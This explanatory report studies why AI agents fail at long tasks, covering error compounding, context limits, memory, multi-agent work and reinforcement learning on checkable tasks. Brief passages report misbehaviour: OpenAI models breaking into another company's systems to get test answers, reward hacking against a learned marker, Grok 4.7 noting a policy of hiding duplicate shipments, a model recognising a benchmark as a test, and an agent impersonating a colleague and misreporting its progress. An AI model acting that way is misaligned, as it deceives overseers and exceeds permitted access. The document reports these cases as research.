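The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in the newer data. Zhao could compare runs from separate batches for five of the strongest models, and three of them clearly showed a rising hazard. When the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed one. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, and that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard work as short ones. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

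The same numbers also have a less dramatic interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task usually end the same way, which suggests that many failures come from something the model can't do rather than from random slips. Zhao's method would register that agreement as a rising hazard even if nothing got worse during the task.

So the overall curve is useful for predicting how many tasks in a mixed set an agent will finish, but it doesn't show whether an agent that has worked without trouble for six hours has become more or less likely to fail in the seventh.

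### Telling long tasks from hard ones

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's success rate on a long task with its success rates on the shorter stages that make it up. Suppose an agent repairs a bug 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. If a longer task requires four such repairs, and each succeeds or fails independently, the agent should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). An agent that succeeds at that rate has shown no weakness specific to long tasks.

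If the agent manages only 10%, compounding can't explain the shortfall from the expected 41%. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, the agent may have lost track of the goal, or a long record of its own actions may have distracted it. Peng and colleagues measure the shortfall with a "horizon residual", the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means the success rates on the short stages exactly predict the success rate on the long task. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it learned from one repair how to do the next.

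For the comparison to be fair, the agent needs the same tools and budget in both conditions, and the researchers have to divide the task into stages before they see the results. Starting the agent at a particular stage can still give it a hint about which part of the code to work on.

Peng and colleagues didn't measure any residuals, and they found no published study that carried out the whole procedure. One of the two benchmarks they discuss that come close is SWE-Milestone, where agents scored roughly 80% or more on software milestones when each one began from a clean copy of the code. When they had to keep building on their own code, the best score was 38%. Ordinary compounding might account for much of what looks like a severe penalty for long tasks, but nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole sequence.

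ChainSWE provides stronger evidence that long tasks are harder than independent errors alone would make them. It contains 100 chains of about three bugs each, taken from 54 software projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code they started from contained correct fixes for the earlier ones, and 36.5% when it contained their own earlier changes. Independent errors would make an agent less likely to complete a whole chain, but they wouldn't change its success rate on each bug.

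The agents' earlier work explains only some of their failures. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code. The other 345 were probably on bugs that were too hard for them anyway. The benchmark also counts a single bad edit as three failures if that edit makes two later repairs impossible.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

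An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely just by being in the text it reads. A language model learns to produce plausible continuations, and a plausible continuation of a page full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and designed an experiment to separate it from the general difficulty of reading a long text.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test.

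If the error rate had been constant, a 50% chance of making an error within 15 turns would mean an error on about 4.5% of turns. But the error rate rose as the task continued. The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do. The errors came from having to keep an accurate total while also looking up the next number.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some right and some wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, any drop in accuracy must come from the length of the text. Smaller models did get worse, but very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed nearly perfect, so making models bigger had largely fixed the problem with length. It had not fixed self-conditioning. When the history contained mistakes, accuracy fell for the large models too, and it fell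 further as the share of mistakes increased.

Reasoning before each answer did fix it. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. They also point out that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the text, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

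Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up a list of more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If every step carried the same risk, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540.

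These are 2025 models, and today's leading agents all reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow form is probably not their main problem. A related effect may still be common among agents. Sinha and colleagues read other people's descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a search that had already failed. That estimate depends on how they interpreted the descriptions. Reasoning also can't remove a bad edit from a shared code base, which is the situation ChainSWE tests.

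### What repair can do

Voting is the easiest repair to analyse. Suppose an agent attempts each step three times and goes with the majority. The result is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. If the attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. The even-chance horizon rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the cost.

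Voting helps most when the agent already makes few errors. With a 10% error rate, a vote of three reduces errors only to 2.8%, and the horizon grows from about 7 steps to 24. With a 0.1% error rate, the horizon grows from 693 steps to more than 200,000.

These gains disappear when the attempts share their errors. Suppose that the model fails one step in a thousand no matter how many times it tries. Voting can't correct those steps, so the horizon can never exceed about 693 steps. METR's repeated runs suggest that shared errors are common at the level of whole tasks, since a model that fails a task once usually fails it again.

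In the running-total experiment, majority voting improved results only marginally, even when the votes used as much text as step-by-step reasoning would have. One likely reason is that all the attempts in a turn continued from the same history, including any earlier mistakes.

A test often corrects errors better than a vote because it adds information the model doesn't have. An agent fixing the online shop's discount bug can make a dozen bad edits and still succeed, as long as the test fails after each one and the agent keeps trying. Its success depends much less on its error rate per edit than on whether it eventually finds a working edit and whether the tests catch the ones that don't work.

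Without such a check, asking a model to review its own work is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals before every turn. Some did better at first but used up their context windows sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, likewise reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets outside information.

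Mistakes are easier to detect in bounded tasks, which gives these tasks a large advantage regardless of their length. In a three-week programming job, good tests may let an agent fix nearly every mistake. In a three-week research project, an agent may choose an unsuitable measure on the first day and not find out until someone reads the results.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on a very long version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier research had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but that their success fell to zero as more disks were added. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks,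 which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier moves or positions. The model had to return the next move and the new position, which became the starting point for the next request.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins with a required lead of k votes is

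1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would leave about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the wrong move, or about one expected mistake in a million moves. A lead of three reduces the chance to one in a billion, so a million-move run should succeed about 99.9% of the time. Each further vote in the required lead allows roughly a thousand times as many steps, so the cost per step grows very slowly as tasks get longer.

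The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, but shared mistakes were still a risk. Some moves drew two wrong answers in a row much more often than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit such mistakes, the researchers discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

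The experiment shows that compounding errors don't by themselves prevent a language model from doing very long tasks. But the puzzle is about as favourable to voting as a task can be. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps. Each step had one right answer under that strategy, so the system could count votes by matching answers exactly, and the position of the disks contained all the information the model needed. A short ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle.

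Voting becomes impractical when a step contains many decisions. Two programmers, or two runs of a model, will rarely write the same 200 lines of code even if both versions work, so there may be no identical answers to count. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of decisions in each step. Another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but it would make errors of its own.

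The research team choosing its next six months of work has no list of steps to vote on. An agent asked three times what to study may recommend three different questions, each with a sensible argument. If it recommends the same question every time, the team learns what the model tends to suggest but still has to find out whether the question is any good.

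## Limited context, memory and planning in long runs

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suited a language model because the position of the disks contained everything the model needed to choose the next move. In most long jobs, the next move also depends on something the agent read or decided hours earlier. The agent has to store that information and recognize when it is relevant.

### How a run loses information

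Suppose an agent has to move the online shop to a new payment company. Its instructions take up 2,000 tokens and include a request to keep the old order numbers, because the warehouse uses them. The context window holds 200,000 tokens. If each step adds 5,000 tokens of commands, files and error messages, the window fills up after about 40 steps.

The software around the model then has to make room, either by deleting the oldest material or by having the model replace it with a summary. In this case, the model writes in its summary that the new payment company is connected and that 12 tests still fail. It leaves out the order numbers because nothing in the first 40 steps involved them. At step 90, the agent discovers that the payment company issues its own order numbers and switches the shop to those. All the tests pass, but the next morning the warehouse can't match its parcels to any orders.

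Web pages fill the window much faster. Gaur and Lane (2026) note in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* that web agents routinely take in tens of thousands of tokens of page code at every step. At 30,000 tokens a step, the same window would fill up during the seventh step.

The reading also grows faster than the run, because each step requires reading all the text so far. The 40 steps in the shop example produce 200,000 tokens but require reading about 4 million. Companies can store and reuse part of that computation, which makes it cheaper.

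A long task doesn't always need a long context window. Chen and colleagues point out that the surrounding software can keep an agent working through many steps by continually discarding old material, though it may discard something the agent still needs. Even a model with a very large context window has no lasting memory if each session starts without information from earlier ones.

### Text that fits but has no effect

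An agent can also overlook text that is still in its context window. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent instructed never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of internal mail, it answered a polite message from an outsider, although the instruction was still in the window.

Language models have trouble with long runs partly because of how they use earlier text. To produce each new token, a model assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. As the text gets longer, the one sentence that matters competes with more material for that weight. Training can still teach a model to give that sentence a large weight, so models can learn to use more of their context window without the window getting larger.

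In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on live websites. They took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two parts, with the second depending on a detail from the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated browsing between the two parts until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

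GPT-4.1 completed 44% of the tasks with no unrelated records and 3% at 150,000 tokens, while o4-mini's completion rate fell from 46% to 21%. o4-mini's rate may have fallen less because it was the only one of the four models in the study that reasoned before acting.

Many agents carried on with the unrelated browsing they had seen last. Even those that returned to the right website completed only 25% to 48% of the tasks, depending on the model. One agent was supposed to look for cruises from Miami to the Bahamas. It returned to the right cruise company's site, ran a general search without the route, and stopped.

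Length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The researchers also moved each agent to an unrelated website before the second part, and success fell sharply as soon as they inserted any unrelated records. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), accuracy also fell in longer runs partly for reasons other than length. At the same total length, models did worse when they had to find the answer in dense tool output. They also had trouble tracking values that changed over many steps.

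### Where long runs go wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON to find out how agents fail as tasks get longer. Its more than 700 tasks involve websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and the researchers lengthened them by adding subtasks. Across more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, success rates stayed fairly steady or declined gradually as tasks first got longer, then dropped abruptly.

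If errors were independent, success would fall most with the first few subtasks added. An abrupt drop later suggests instead that the subtasks interfere with one another, though the added subtasks may also have been harder.

The researchers then had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, and they concluded that planning and memory failures dominate in long tasks. For memory, that conclusion goes further than the totals support, because memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of failures. The rest came from bad plans, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and the build-up of earlier mistakes.

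The boundaries between these categories are blurry. An agent that overlooks the rule about order numbers will write a bad plan, and someone reading the record may see only the bad plan. When two experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many of the mistakes that ruin a run happen early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Half of those mistakes occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible another 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence.

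The paper opens with an example from other published work, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

These figures need some care because a language model did the labelling and most of the runs weren't very long, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another. In the collection that supplied most of the runs, 45% of one hand-built team's failed runs ended when a content filter cut off the lead agent, which has little to do with memory. The researchers also studied only failures, which excludes every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. Their results therefore show that agents can overlook plain evidence for a long time, but they don't show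 how often this happens.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent on a long task has to decide how much effort each part deserves and when to give up on an approach. Take an approach that has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, it succeeds in any given hour with a probability of 30%. After four hours without success, the chance that it is workable has fallen to

0.5 × 0.7⁴ / (0.5 × 0.7⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 0.19

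or 19%, and it is probably time to try something else. An agent that has lost its record of those four hours has no reason to lower its estimate from 50%. So poor memory can look like stubbornness.

But agents also repeat failed actions when they can still see the earlier attempts. In the study by Chung and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got stuck in loops in more than 40% of their runs, usually repeating the same useless action until they reached the step limit. Telling them to recognise the loop and try something else often didn't help. Claude 3.7 was more prone to stopping early and ended 16% of its runs with the task unfinished.

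At least one of the strongest current models still stops too early. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The cause isn't clear from that figure, but a full context window seems unlikely because the model hadn't run anything yet.

More computing power doesn't reliably improve agents' plans. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor choosing among several attempts reliably improved results. Longer reasoning stopped helping once there was too much in the context. Making several attempts didn't help much because the agents couldn't dependably tell which one had worked.

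Outside checks made a much bigger difference on TravelPlanner, a test in which a model plans a trip that has to meet many conditions at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models managed about 10%. When researchers added programs that checked the plans and pointed out errors, the best result rose to about 65%. Those models are old now, but the size of the jump suggests they could often repair a plan once they were told what was wrong with it.

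### A year of running a vending machine

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that are no longer among the best, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has results for newer ones. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even reliable ones can go out of business.

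A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs puts the average output at 60 to 100 million tokens. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model has a context window of 69,000 tokens, and the software automatically trims old material. If so, the model produces roughly a thousand times as much text as it can take in at once. To compensate, it gets tools for writing notes and setting reminders.

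In the original Vending-Bench, every model had some runs that fell apart, for example because it forgot orders or got stuck in a loop, as Wang, Wen and colleagues recount. The leading models in the new version use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs found no sign that their performance deteriorates. These are the average balances at the end of the year, rounded to the nearest $100, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

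| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Models still make memory errors. Andon Labs says they misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the correct price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

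Much of the difference between models now comes from business skill. The top models get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Newer models don't always do better; Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model identified the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as a likely set-up. A larger context window wouldn't have fixed this suspicion or the model's habit of placing only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

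The test's makers estimate that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. So the best models can now keep a simple business going for thousands of messages, but they don't run it especially well.

The vending machine is also an easy test of memory. The goal never changes, each week is much like the last, and a page of notes about stock, prices and suppliers covers most of what the agent needs. But in a software project, each month's work can depend on hundreds of earlier decisions, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will matter.

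### Longer windows, summaries and notes

A longer context window lets an agent run for more steps before it has to drop earlier text. In the payment example, a window three times as large would still have contained the rule about order numbers at step 90. The agent might still have overlooked the rule, and each step would have cost more to run because the agent had more text to read.

Another option is to put less text into the context window. Gaur and Lane propose a separate call to a model that reads the whole web page but returns only the elements relevant to the task. The call is repeated only when a simple detector triggers it. This keeps the rest of the page out of the main context window, but the separate call may omit something that becomes important ten steps later.

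Summaries have the same weakness, and the losses compound when each summary is based on the previous one. If each preserves 95% of the facts that will matter later, about 60% of those facts are left after ten rounds. Summaries can also become clutter. Albayaydh and colleagues describe programming agents that, in long conversations, reread files they had already processed and wrote redundant summaries, which left less room for useful material.

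An agent can avoid permanently losing information by writing a new summary from the full history each time. Chung and colleagues tried this by having the model write down what was relevant to its current subtask before every action. This modestly improved the results of three models at 150,000 tokens. But the full history still has to fit in the context window, and the model has to read it twice at every step.

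Written notes preserve exact wording. If the agent copies the rule about order numbers into a file at the start and rereads that file after every summary, the rule survives however long the run lasts. Notes preserve bad decisions too. Andon Labs found that in one of the vending-machine runs, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Notes also go out of date, and an agent that trusts an old one may undo its own later work.

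When there are too many notes to reread, the agent needs a searchable external memory. This can hold far more than any context window, but the agent has to work out what to search for. At step 90, it would have to infer that a rule about order numbers might exist before it could search for one. In *AgentLongBench*, search and memory tools did not reliably help agents keep track of changing information. This may be because a search for the current stock level also returns all the earlier stock levels, which look almost the same.

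An agent's performance on long tasks depends heavily on how well the surrounding software combines these methods. Chen and colleagues found that this software often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model can finish measurably longer tasks with better software. Agents can therefore improve somewhat on long tasks without a better model, and a benchmark score always measures the model and its software together.

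### Splitting the work among agents

A lead agent can divide a job among several helpers, each with its own fresh context window, so the whole job doesn't have to fit in one. If one helper works on refunds, its context doesn't include the file listings and failed attempts from another helper's work on the checkout page. It also starts without anyone's earlier mistakes in its context. A single agent can get some of the same benefit from Context-Folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues describe. The agent opens a side branch for a subtask and keeps only a short summary when the branch is finished.

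The helpers have only the information the lead agent gives them. If the lead agent has built up 150,000 tokens of material and writes a 2,000-token brief, the brief contains little more than 1% of it. A longer brief passes on more but takes up more of the helper's fresh context window. To write a good brief, the lead agent must also predict what each helper will need, which is the same difficulty as in writing a summary.

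The parts then have to fit together. One helper might record payments in cents while another records refunds in dollars. Each part could pass its own tests, and the shop would still refund a hundred times too much or too little. To catch this, an agent has to examine both parts closely, and on a large job it may also run out of context.

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that the overhead of coordination often cancels out the benefits of working as a team. Only two of the 27 papers in their review focus mainly on coordination, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

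Wang, Wen and colleagues examined failures in systems built as teams of agents. Only 11 of the 95 original mistakes arose in the agents' messages, shared memory or division of labour, and ten of those happened while the system was setting up the task. Another 71 arose in the goals, plans and information that the agents were working from. Teamwork can still make such mistakes worse, because other agents may accept a wrong result and build on it.

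This doesn't show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks. A fair test would give a single agent the same model and total budget as the team, since five agents may outperform one just because they use five times the computing power. It should also cover different kinds of work. Searching a thousand documents for a name is easy to divide among agents because each document can be read independently. Teams will probably help least on tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as the long tasks behind METR's time horizons.

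### How much of the gap context explains

Limited context explains part of why models struggle with long tasks. In HORIZON, the researchers traced just over a quarter of failures to memory or false assumptions. The true share could be higher, because some planning errors probably began with forgotten information. It could also be lower for today's best models, because they run the vending machine steadily.

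Work can also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An employee who has spent years at a company knows which customers get special terms and which parts of the code are risky to change. A larger context window can hold that information only after someone has recorded it. Contractors took much longer than METR's own maintainers to fix METR's code, which gives some idea of how much familiarity can help.

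Missing knowledge of this sort may be one reason agents struggle with private company code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) presented results on ten tasks, such as getting billing right or migrating customers, that depend on companies' own rules and coding conventions. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had a success rate of 38.8%. With only ten tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of missing knowledge from ordinary difficulty. Giving the same agents a written guide to each company's conventions would show how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing them.

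Unclear goals are a different problem. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June 2026, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions on difficult software tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks.

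An agent with a larger context window would still have to judge which measure of success is worth pursuing. The research team could give the agent every relevant paper, the specifications of all the team's equipment, and a frank account of what each of the five people does well, but the agent would still have to decide which question deserves the next six months.

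## Why training works best where answers can be checked

The method behind much of AI's recent progress trains a model on feedback about which of its many attempts were good, so it works best on tasks that a program can check. A program can test a bug fix in seconds. A model could learn to choose research questions the same way, but it can take months to find out whether a question was good, and the experts who judge the result may disagree.

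### Learning from marks

A language model first trains on ordinary text, which teaches it what people tend to write, including a lot of bad code and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then gives it practice at getting things right.

In the case of the online shop's discount bug, the model might make eight separate attempts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program runs the tests after each attempt and gives a mark of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. If three attempts pass, the average mark is 3/8, so each passing attempt is 5/8 above average and each failing one is 3/8 below. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the passing attempts slightly more likely and the failing ones slightly less likely. One common version of the rule is

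change in the model ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log pᵢ

where rᵢ is the mark for attempt i, r̄ is the average mark, and ∇ log pᵢ is the adjustment that would make attempt i more likely.

Training repeats this process on an enormous number of bugs, sums and proofs. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution or even know one. If the passing attempts often include rereading the error message before editing the code, the model will do that more often.

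If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. The variance of the marks is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The model therefore learns very little from tasks it almost never completes, including many long ones.

### When no program can do the marking

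Training a model on research plans might take 100,000 marked attempts. If an expert spent an hour on each, the marking would take about 50 years of full-time work. By comparison, one program checked a 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The expert could also judge only whether a plan looks good, because finding out whether it is good requires doing the research.

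Experts disagree too, though paying more of them to mark each plan mostly solves the problem of random disagreement. Averaging independent marks from four experts halves the random error compared with using one. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that the experts share. If most of them are slightly too impressed by confident writing, training will make the model write more confidently whether or not its plans improve.

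Developers can make marking cheap by training a second model to score answers as human markers would. The first model then learns to produce whatever the second one scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve, and the marker's errors are independent of quality and just as variable. A perfect marker choosing the best of 100 plans would pick one about 2.5 standard deviations above average. An imperfect marker would pick one that it rated 3.5 standard deviations above average, but whose true quality was only about 1.8 above. Training repeats this kind of selection many times, and the model can learn to produce plans that exploit the marker's errors. The errors are then no longer independent of quality, and the marks become even less informative.

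Automatic checks have loopholes too. A program can pass a careless test by returning the right answer only in the cases tested. Clark describes OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a test. But once developers find a loophole in a checking program, they can usually close it, and the program then checks every later attempt in the same way. It's much harder to get a thousand human markers to stop preferring confident writing.

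### Why long attempts teach less

With a budget of one billion tokens, a developer can run 100,000 attempts at a task that takes 10,000 tokens, but only 100 at one that takes 10 million. If the model succeeds at the long task 1% of the time, 100 attempts will produce one success on average, with a 37% chance of none.

The marks from long attempts are also harder to learn from. An agent might take 1,000 steps and make only one bad decision, but training on a single failing mark at the end makes all 1,000 steps less likely, including the 999 good ones. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem. Over many attempts, the penalties on good steps tend to cancel out because those steps also appear in successful runs, but long tasks don't allow many attempts.

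The number of attempts needed depends on how much each decision affects the outcome. Suppose an agent faces the same choice between two approaches in every attempt, and picks each half the time. If the better approach raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 400 attempts for the difference to stand out from chance (by two standard errors). If the better approach adds only one percentage point, it takes about 40,000. Training can therefore pick up both effects with 100,000 attempts, but can't reliably pick up either with 100.

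Developers can reduce the problem by grading work along the way or by starting some attempts from a half-finished job. Both methods need a way to tell whether half-finished work is any good. Software and formal mathematics often have one. A program that passes 600 of 1,000 tests is usually further along than one that passes 200. The 17-million-line proof that Sutherland checked has 175,187 files, and a computer can confirm that each is free of errors, though not that it will be useful for the final result. A team two months into a research programme may have no comparable way to check its progress.

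A task's length hurts training more when its goal is unclear. If a long task can be checked, developers can recover some of the information lost to its length by checking its parts.

### Famous problems with exact statements

Some mathematical problems are long and hard but completely clear, so they are a good test of whether a task's length and difficulty matter more than its clarity. Experts may work on one for decades, but the question fits in a few lines and a computer can check a proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write proofs that a small program can verify step by step.

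In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. OpenAI's model found a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n, and supplied a Lean proof. Anthropic had separately reached a similar result. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input.

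OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in the same month. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, and the company said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, another central conjecture, on the same day, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

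The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof mentioned above, which Alpöge and Claude had found. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the proof within a day and that several independent checking programs accepted it.

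Although this last result is the most famous, it isn't the best evidence of what models can do alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which Alpöge guided the search, beginning with an easier version of the problem, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude had tried the problem in an earlier challenge and failed, though it improved a related bound. That model may have been weaker than the one Alpöge used, so the failure doesn't show how much the guidance mattered,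 but Alpöge did at least some of the work of deciding where to look.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has no such complication. One attempt takes 14 million tokens, as many as 1,400 exercises of 10,000 tokens each, so the model had probably practised mostly on much shorter problems. If so, what it learned on short, checkable problems carried over to a very long one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone stops models.

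The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. That seems plausible for tests that are quick and cheap, but many definite tests are slow and expensive. A builder waits 28 days to test a concrete floor, and a drug trial can take years. Training needs a huge number of test results, and tests this slow provide far less feedback than a proof checker does.

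### Someone still has to state the problem

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but not that the statement is the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, which would at least alert someone to the mistake. A mistake that made a hard theorem trivially true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the easy proof.

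Mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and experts had carefully checked the wording. Newer results often haven't been stated and checked this way. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in the library. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but readers could have wrongly assumed that "checked in Lean" covered the whole paper.

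Even in mathematics, people do some of the open-ended work before the checkable work starts. They decide which questions matter and turn them into exact statements. For the most famous problems, they did this long before anyone tried a model on them.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026, applies a similar test to software. The agent gets a program that it can run but can't look inside, along with its documentation and some example inputs. It has to design and write a whole new program that produces exactly the same output. It can run any input through the original to see what the output should be, so it never has to guess what counts as correct.

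Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a list of expected answers. Scoring also takes place on a separate system that doesn't have the original program. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Across all models tested, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The programs it rebuilt include pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Clark reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

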